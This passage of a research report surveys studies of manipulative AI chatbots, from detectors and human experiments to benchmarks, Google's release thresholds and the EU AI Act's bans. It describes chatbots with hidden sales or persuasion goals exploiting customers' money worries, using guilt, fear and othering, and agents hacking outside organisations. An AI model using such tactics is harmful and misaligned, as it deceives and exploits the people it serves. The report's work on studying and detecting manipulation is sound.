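The most effective assistants were also harder to detect. Malicious assistants told to plan before speaking received lower manipulation scores, and simulated users accepted their advice 15% of the time after one reply and 36% after two, compared with 2% and 6% without planning. These acceptance rates may not carry over to people. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users leave more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely end the conversation.

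General-purpose models have also had mixed results as detectors in other tests. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) reports scores between 65% and 90% for models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The models were consistently weak on content that undermines a person's autonomy.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, trained detectors specifically for the task. They took the position of an outside auditor who sees a customer's conversation with a company's chatbot but not the company's instructions. They first asked each of 15 models to choose between two options 20 times without a sales goal, to establish what honest advice would look like, and kept the cases where the model clearly preferred one. They then instructed it to promote the other option. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without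 a sales goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money worries to promote it. Detectors were tested on replies that pushed an option, half of which exploited what the customer had disclosed. Trained detectors told the two kinds apart with 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models without that training reached at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

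The detectors made more mistakes with vulnerable customers. For the nine open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for customers who had indicated they were not vulnerable, for example by saying that money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles. They recommend human review, or a lower threshold for raising an alarm, when a customer has disclosed distress or money worries.

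Proving who is responsible is harder than spotting exploitation, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. Detectors trained only on openly promotional replies could still recognise exploitation when the company had told the chatbot to hide its goal. But when they compared a reply written with a company goal to one written without, they ranked the two correctly only 53% to 61% of the time. Training on more varied examples raised the lower figure to 84%. A simpler remedy is to require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals, so that auditors can look them up. The study covers only single replies to invented customers and does not measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

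### Whose expectations count

All these methods need a standard of honest behaviour, and people differ in what they expect. Ward and colleagues describe appealing to a user's biases and emotions as one covert way to influence the user. A commenter on their post objects that anything could appeal to someone's biases, so covert influence has no coherent definition that a recommender could follow. Any classification would then depend on subjective judgement or arbitrary social norms.

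Relative entropy makes this dependence explicit but does not remove it. An adviser that recommends A 60% of the time gives 0.0201 nats of evidence per message to a customer who expects an even split, but none to a customer who knows that the adviser earns a commission on A and expects exactly this bias. The relative entropy is lower for the second customer, even though that customer is not deceived. A low value therefore indicates covertness only if the target expects an honest adviser.

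People also differ in how much they notice. Karabag and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a mathematical result showing that summarising or discarding observations can never increase the relative entropy. A customer who remembers only half of the adviser's messages, chosen at random, needs to receive about 298 messages to detect the 60% bias, instead of 149. An auditor with complete records can therefore easily detect behaviour that a tired customer misses.

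An auditor can avoid some of this subjectivity by comparing a chatbot's advice with a fixed reference. Jiang and colleagues use the advice the chatbot gives before it has a sales goal. This comparison shows whether the company's instructions changed the advice, and the result is the same for every customer. It does not show whether a particular customer was aware of the change. To determine that, the auditor would still need to test whether the customer can predict the chatbot's recommendations.

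## Experiments in which AI tries to sway people

Catching an assistant pushing an option does not establish that anyone followed its advice. To find that out, researchers have to measure people before and after a conversation. In the terms of a decision model, let $b(s)$ be the belief of a person in state $s$, on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with a system that follows policy $\pi$ changes this belief on average by

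$$\Delta_\pi = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[b(s') - b(s)].$$

A system's propensity, or how often it takes manipulative actions, is part of $\pi$. Its efficacy is $\Delta_\pi - \Delta_0$, where $\Delta_0$ is the average change in a comparison group. The response model $T$ links the two, and it cannot be inferred from a count of actions.

In most of the experiments below, researchers told the system what to promote. The results therefore show how people respond, but not whether training would give a system such a goal.

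### Nine studies in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in March 2026. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Each considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements, and gave a rating from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

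- **Explicit steering.** The participant chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Cards.** The participant turned over six cards with short texts that together favoured one side, and did not use AI.

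Participants then gave a second rating and made two decisions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. In the health studies, they could ask to see an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

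A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint of 50 to the side that the model or cards favoured. It was "strengthened" if the participant already leaned that way, or was neutral, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the extreme, for instance from 60 to 80. These measures lose some information. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. The published counts give these percentages:

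| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
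| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where both versions changed beliefs far more often than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. In the policy studies, both versions significantly changed beliefs and increased petition signatures, but the difference in donations was not significant. In health, explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, while non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, possibly because the model's safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

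Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These tests pooled the three conditions, so they show, for example, that people in India were more willing to pay for a supplement, but not that the AI influenced them more.

### What the cards can rule out

People may change their answer just because they are asked twice, and reading a one-sided text may change it further. The card group experienced both, so neither can explain the extra changes in the AI groups. But the cards were also meant to influence people, so the card group is not an inaction baseline. If the cards did influence people, the comparison understates the AI's effect relative to no influence.

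Using the cards as a baseline matters most when comparing subjects. The cards strengthened 58% of beliefs about health but only 17% of those about finance, perhaps because participants trusted the focus-group reviews on the health cards more than the analysts' views on the finance cards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health topics, which is true relative to the cards. Among participants who experienced explicit steering, however, the AI strengthened beliefs most often in health (59%) and least often in finance (49%).

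Comparing the chatbot with the cards also cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary conversation. A chatbot can answer questions and respond to objections, so an honest one arguing for the same side might have persuaded just as many people. For this reason, the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Separating the two effects would require another group whose chatbot was honest or neutral. The researchers tested a neutral chatbot only with simulated participants, and 1.9% of its replies contained manipulative cues.

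### Why more manipulative cues did not mean more influence

In the policy studies, a language model checked every reply for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, "othering" (casting another group as bad or to blame) and raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Despite this gap, the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

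One possible reason is that the arguments accounted for most of the persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a chatbot's replies affected political persuasion more than personalisation did. If the same was true here, extra appeals to fear would have added little.

The cues may also have had opposite effects. Participants changed their beliefs and behaviour less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more often in those that used othering or cast doubt on their surroundings. If so, a total count of cues would combine some that work with others that backfire.

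These correlations do not establish each cue's effect, however, because a chatbot may choose its tactics according to how the conversation is going. Suppose that a guilt appeal raises the chance of changing someone's mind by five percentage points, from 60% to 65% for receptive people and from 20% to 25% for resistant ones. If the chatbot uses guilt on 20 of 100 receptive people and 80 of 100 resistant ones, then 33% of those who hear a guilt appeal change their minds, compared with 52% of those who do not. Guilt appeals would appear to backfire even though they made everyone who heard them more likely to change their mind. To measure their effect, researchers would have to assign guilt appeals at random.

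Errors in counting cues could also hide a relationship. The language model was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set.

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Explicit steering changed significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering on both measures in health and on one in finance. Instructions to manipulate can therefore make a difference, although part of that difference may be due to the rule against deception in the non-explicit version.

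### A neutral chatbot for comparison

An experiment by Sahand Sabour and others (2025), which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites as direct evidence of AI manipulation, tested a neutral chatbot on people. Its 233 participants each worked through three prepared situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one designed to be best and three designed to be harmful in different ways. A harmful option might be a fitness tracker with a low price but a required subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

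Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had instructions with a hidden objective, which gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and 0 for the best one. This is a reward function in words, although nobody trained the model on it. The third version had the same objective and a list of established psychological strategies. All three had a profile of the participant's personality.

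The table shows how often participants shifted towards harmful options:

| Chatbot | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, giving a chatbot a hidden objective increased the share of people who moved towards a harmful option by 26.5 percentage points in financial decisions and 29.5 in emotional ones. The manipulative chatbots' rates alone make people seem easier to influence about money, but many people moved towards a harmful financial option even with the neutral chatbot.

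The experiment found no clear evidence that adding the list of strategies made the chatbot more effective overall. In financial decisions, the odds that a participant rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the hidden objective alone as with the neutral chatbot, and 8.0 times as high when the chatbot also had the strategies. The overall finding agrees with the DeepMind policy results, and suggests that someone who wants to deploy a manipulative chatbot may not need to know much psychology.

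The neutral chatbot is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the hidden objective, but it is not an inaction baseline either. It was meant to help, so some of the difference may come from people it steered away from harm. Each of the six combinations of chatbot and subject had only about 39 people. Participants judged options for an imaginary user, and the researchers excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been more vulnerable.

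### Warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment from October 2026 in which 488 participants in the United States asked a version of Gemini for advice. The chatbot secretly promoted a harmful belief, for instance by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The experiment disclosed the chatbot's tactics to about half of the participants, chosen at random.

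For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a label to see the manipulative phrase, how the tactic might affect them and the motive behind it. They could also view a summary of the whole conversation.

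Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The shifts varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of 25 and 23 points, but the 12-point difference is large and statistically clear. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

The percentage is less certain than the difference, because both groups used the manipulative chatbot. Participants chose from topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise somewhat on a second measurement. If ratings would have risen by 3 points without the chatbot, the interface removed 12 of the 12.3 points that the chatbot caused, or 98%. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of the warnings well, but not how much of the chatbot's influence remained.

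The interface also had information that a real warning system would lack. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan stating which tactic and motive it would use, if any, and the interface took its labels from these plans. The researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but a language model hardly agreed with two human annotators (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), who agreed only moderately with each other. The result therefore shows what warnings could achieve with a near-perfect detector.

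The experiment also did not include an honest chatbot, so it could not test whether false warnings would make people reject good advice. Trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation.

Even with the warnings, 40.5% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more (correlation 0.28), but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place. The most useful warning might be one that helps people leave the conversation, but this study could not test that because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

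### Tests without human subjects

Experiments with thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people with a simulated user. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in five categories: emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, civic issues, shopping and life planning. GPT-4o plays a user with given vulnerabilities for four turns, while the model under test plays an assistant with a private instruction about its main objective. Another copy of GPT-4o, which also sees the assistant's private reasoning, then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

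Of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the rest. All four were among the five most capable models in a public ranking that covered 12 of the 13. GPT-5.4 ranked second in capability but scored lower for manipulation, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative. The most common strategies included flattering feedback and tactical deception. No model flatly denied established facts in any of the 13,000 conversations.

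The total score measures propensity. To measure efficacy, Yue and colleagues use an index of the simulated user's resistance, from 0 (complete surrender) to 1 (full independence). Its correlation with the total score was −0.89, a far closer relationship than DeepMind found with people. This is partly because each data point averages 200 conversations, which removes the differences between individual users. The same judge also scored both sides of each conversation, so a reply it rated as manipulative could have influenced its score for the user.

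Simulated users may also respond differently from people. In CogManip, emotional blackmail had the strongest link with lower resistance among simulated users, whereas real people who received guilt appeals in the DeepMind studies changed their beliefs less often. A model's propensity to manipulate also depends on whether its user is simulated. In the DeepMind conversations with simulated participants, explicit steering produced manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies, about twice the rate with people, although the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see the replies.

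CogManip is therefore better for comparing models, or versions of a model, than for estimating how many people would change their minds. It can also show how much a model's behaviour depends on its instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, changed its tactics considerably in response to both benign and malicious prompts.

### What a single session leaves unmeasured

The four tests estimate different parts of a decision model:

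| Test | Actions | Change in the user state | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Share of replies with a cue | Beliefs, requests and payments | One-sided cards |
| Hidden-objective experiment | Strategies the chatbots used | Ratings of four options | Neutral chatbot |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Tactics in the chatbot's plans | Belief and confidence | Same chatbot without warnings |
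| Yue and colleagues | Scores for 15 strategies | Resistance of a simulated user | Other models |

All of them measure the user state just after a conversation, which reveals little about the long run. Suppose that each conversation shifts a belief by 10 points, and that a share $\rho$ of the accumulated shift remains when the next conversation begins. After $n$ conversations, the total shift is

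$$10 \cdot \frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}.$$

| Share that remains | After 1 conversation | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| 80% | 10 | 34 | 49 |

A study of one conversation cannot distinguish between these cases. Researchers could estimate $\rho$ by asking the same people again a few weeks later, without another conversation in between. Repeated conversations would show whether each one has the same effect. The effect might shrink as people become wary, as drivers did with the self-driving car that kept pulling in front of them, or grow as they come to trust the chatbot. Warnings might also become less effective if people see them every day.

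Single-session experiments also miss changes in habits, such as how often someone returns to a chatbot or whether they stop asking friends for advice. A system rewarded for engagement would benefit most from these changes. Experiments on social media feeds have followed people for seven or eight weeks, so longer studies of chatbots should be feasible. King lists audio and video, AI agents, and discussions of deeply held beliefs among DeepMind's next steps for research on manipulation, but not longer studies.

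### How developers use the results

Google uses these measurements when it decides whether to release a model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Google still labels this level exploratory. Google measures the increase in risk against a baseline without generative AI, and the cards serve as that baseline in the DeepMind studies.

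The decision proceeds as follows:

1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and tests later versions again if their capabilities have increased enough to matter.
2. An "alert threshold" is designed to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses it, Google examines how close the model is and draws up a response.
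3. If the model has not reached the critical level, Google considers the risk acceptable.
4. If it has, Google can still release the model once it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One consideration is whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model influenced people more than the non-AI baseline did, but not significantly more than earlier Gemini models. It also stayed below the alert threshold, so Google did not treat manipulation as an obstacle to release. The comparison with earlier models indicates whether the new one adds risk, but it cannot establish that the earlier ones were safe.

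The threshold concerns what a model can do to people, so a model that readily attempts manipulation can still fall below the critical level. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone on topics such as radicalisation, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did. Leaving propensity out of the threshold is defensible if such a model's attempts have little effect, but the effect on someone already drawn to extremism could differ from the effect on a volunteer choosing between two funds.

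Google also classifies harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, where someone uses a model to cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that learned from its users' ratings to encourage gambling would not fit that description, because nobody would be misusing it. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm in some areas, though not for manipulation.

Severe harms matter most to these decisions, but researchers cannot ethically cause them in experiments. They measure small donations and invented investments instead, and developers have to judge what the results imply for severe harm. The same difficulty affects the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, which applies only when significant harm is involved. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises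 the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. For a newer model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing for harmful manipulation. Outside testers could make an assessment more credible, especially if they chose the comparison group.

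## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Google decides for itself how much influence makes a model too dangerous to release. In the European Union, the law also sets a limit. The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, bans several AI practices in its Article 5. Two of the bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, concern manipulation:

- Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
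- Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a particular social or economic situation. Here too, the system must materially distort behaviour or aim to, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely.

Nobody may sell, deploy or use such a system in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a ban applies only if all its conditions are met at once and there is a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission favours a narrow reading because violations carry the Act's highest fines, which are up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide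 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This causal chain resembles the path through the reader's interests in the news recommender's diagram. Under the law, however, an authority needs evidence for each link, not just a possible path.

### The technique

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The ban does not require techniques to be covert, because people may notice an attempt to manipulate them and still be unable to resist it. A chatbot's plea for its user not to log off could therefore qualify as manipulative.

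The Commission applies "purposefully" even to systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, either from their training data or by gaming human feedback, although the word suggests a human plan. It exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the developer has taken appropriate precautions. This exception could be hard to apply, because a developer who had added safety examples to the training data could claim to have been careful, yet Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to encourage gambling and drug use even when such examples made up most of the data.

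In a sequential model, the relevant quantity is how often the policy chooses manipulative actions in each state. Conversation logs and tests with invented users can provide evidence of this. To establish the objective, an authority could examine the reward function and the system's instructions, then check whether the conduct changes when the sales goal is removed.

### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

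For a decision $d$ by a person in state $s$, the distortion is

$$P(d \mid \pi, s) - P(d \mid \pi_0, s),$$

where $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ is a comparison policy without the technique. The Act requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done, but does not specify $\pi_0$. A randomised experiment provides the best evidence. The European Commission does not require proof that the distortion has already happened, only sufficient indication that the system is likely to cause it or capable of doing so. A well-tested response model could therefore count as evidence too.

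Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they may look at specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This matters because an average can hide harm to a few susceptible people, as with the chatbots that encouraged only gameable users.

To make an informed decision, a user must know the options, their risks and the system's possible effects on the user's behaviour. The relevant measure is the gap between the user's beliefs about these and the facts. As with the prosecutor and the judge, comparing users who understand the system's strategy with users who do not would show how much this gap matters. Avoiding falsehoods would not be a complete defence, because EU courts have held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

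The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the Commission associates with openness, accurate information and free consent. A language course, for example, could use subliminal techniques that its students knew about and had agreed to.

### Exploited vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) does not require the AI system to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in the protected groups may already be less able to make one. In the model, the key property is the policy's dependence on the vulnerability, which an auditor could test with pairs of invented users who differ only in age, disability or financial situation.

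The European Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific social or economic situation under Article 5(1)(b). Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, though Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation. Targeting people by a characteristic closely correlated with a protected group, such as a low-income postcode, can qualify, but targeting them by phone model does not. The chatbot that learned to target users who liked red would probably fall outside Article 5(1)(b), even if it were effective at picking out susceptible people.

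### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission sets no numerical threshold for it, but tells authorities to consider the harm's severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, as well as how vulnerable the affected people are. In a sequential model, the harm is the expected loss over the whole run, compared with the loss under $\pi_0$. Bank statements, medical records and repeated surveys could help establish this harm, whereas a count of manipulative replies measures only the technique.

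Two of the Commission's examples show why this element matters. The first is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, which is a harm the ban targets. The second is also human-like and makes users more engaged, but it falls outside the ban because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An auditor who looked only at the design, or at an engagement score, might not be able to tell them apart.

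Authorities must also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. Harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count.

### A companion app that gradually raises spending

Suppose a companion app sells virtual gifts and longer calls, and learns from what its users buy. It tells users it missed them, and mentions gifts when a conversation becomes affectionate. A typical user starts by spending €10 a week, and the amount grows by 3% a week. After a year, the user is spending about €47 a week and has spent €1,217 in total, compared with €520 at the original rate.

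Each step is small, so a short study would probably miss the effect. The table shows how many users a randomised experiment would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that average spending without the sales techniques stays at €10 and that weekly spending has a standard deviation of €15 between users.

| Time since first use | Average weekly spending | Increase | Users needed in each group |
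|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €10.30 | €0.30 | about 39,000 |
| 12 weeks | €14.26 | €4.26 | 195 |
| 26 weeks | €21.57 | €11.57 | 27 |
| 52 weeks | €46.51 | €36.51 | fewer than 10 |

A company could run this experiment by keeping a random group of users on a version without the sales techniques. An authority that receives a complaint a year later may have no such group. It could compare spending before and after, but some users would have spent more anyway as they grew fond of the app. If spending would have grown by 2% a week without the techniques, it would have reached €28, and the techniques would have caused only about half of the increase. Average spending can also rise because people who spend little stop using the app.

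The sales techniques may also appear to have no effect if the comparison starts late. If the authority makes the company remove them after a year, users who are already attached may go on spending €47 a week. The letter assistant seems harmless for the same reason if the baseline starts once its user is dependent.

The requirement that the person take a decision they would not otherwise have taken is also hard to apply here, because no single purchase stands out. Each purchase is about as large as the one before, its price is clear, and by the end of the year the user may sincerely want to buy. The European Commission discusses cumulative effects when it explains harm, but gives no rule for adding up small distortions of many decisions. The authority's best argument may be that the user never knew the app had learned to encourage spending, and so never made an informed decision about it.

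Finally, the authority would have to show that the harm is significant. An extra €697 over a year might be trivial for one user but leave another unable to pay rent. If the app had singled out children or people in debt, the authority could rely on Article 5(1)(b), which requires proof of harm but not of impaired decision-making. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so a consumer authority might have an easier case against the same app.

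### Which of Cohen's criticisms the final text answered

The Commission's original 2021 draft would have banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable because of age or disability. Both bans covered only practices involving physical or psychological harm. Cohen (2023) argued in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that the draft missed the main danger, which is machine learning's ability to find and exploit a particular person's weaknesses.

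The ban on subliminal techniques concerned hidden content, but Cohen argues that influence is manipulative because the intent behind it is hidden. For example, a tobacco company might pay social media personalities to include its products in their posts. Teenagers would see the cigarettes but might not realise that anyone was trying to make them smoke. Subliminal influence is also hard to prove, since a stimulus that a viewer consciously notices is arguably no longer subliminal, and the evidence that subliminal stimuli change behaviour is mixed.

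According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The other points fared less evenly:

| Cohen's criticism of the draft | Final text and guidelines |
|---|---|
| It covers hidden content but not hidden intent | Largely answered by the wider list of techniques |
| It treats vulnerability as a feature of groups | Partly answered: Article 5(1)(b) still does, but Article 5(1)(a) can cover personalised manipulation |
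| Opaque systems make causation hard to prove | Partly answered: a plausible link is enough, but the Commission does not say whom opacity should favour |
| Harm involving outside factors may not count | Mostly unanswered, except where the company could have foreseen and controlled those factors |
| It overlooks financial, cumulative and collective harm | Partly answered: financial harm and cumulative effects now count, but harm must be "significant" |
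| It relies too much on transparency | Mostly unanswered, although the Commission accepts that notices do not always prevent manipulation |

The draft covered systems used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text also bans systems that have this effect, which makes it easier to apply the ban to a system that learned to manipulate through training.

Cohen considers manipulation undesirable even when its aims are good, because it denies people the chance to reflect on those aims. The Commission, however, says the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm.

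### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies can build into products such as companion apps. Model developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission also listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk when enforcement began.

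The Code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, particularly through long interactions in which people cannot readily detect the influence. Developers must evaluate this risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it is not, even without evidence that anyone in particular has been harmed. Experiments like Google DeepMind's are therefore directly relevant. But the Code would probably do little about the companion app, because its maker may use another company's model and its effect on spending may be too limited to count as systemic.

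### Enforcement up to December 2026

National authorities enforce the bans and can act on complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Many countries were slow to prepare. Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the office sent to model developers on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the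 pace and resourcing of enforcement.

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), though an authority could have opened one without announcing it. The first test of the rules, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations. Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million, but under data protection law, according to Mills' *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026).

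Draft procedural rules could help with harm that builds up slowly. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that they would let any of six investigative steps restart the AI Office's five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require AI companions and general chatbots that children can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The authority would then have to assess a change in the user state, without waiting for the harm that may follow. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the boundary between attachment and dependency is unclear, and that each session may look harmless on its own.

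The proposal would also stop these systems from reusing what a child said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This would make it harder to tailor influence to a child over time. Without the safety exception, a chatbot could overlook suicidal thoughts that a child had mentioned the night before.
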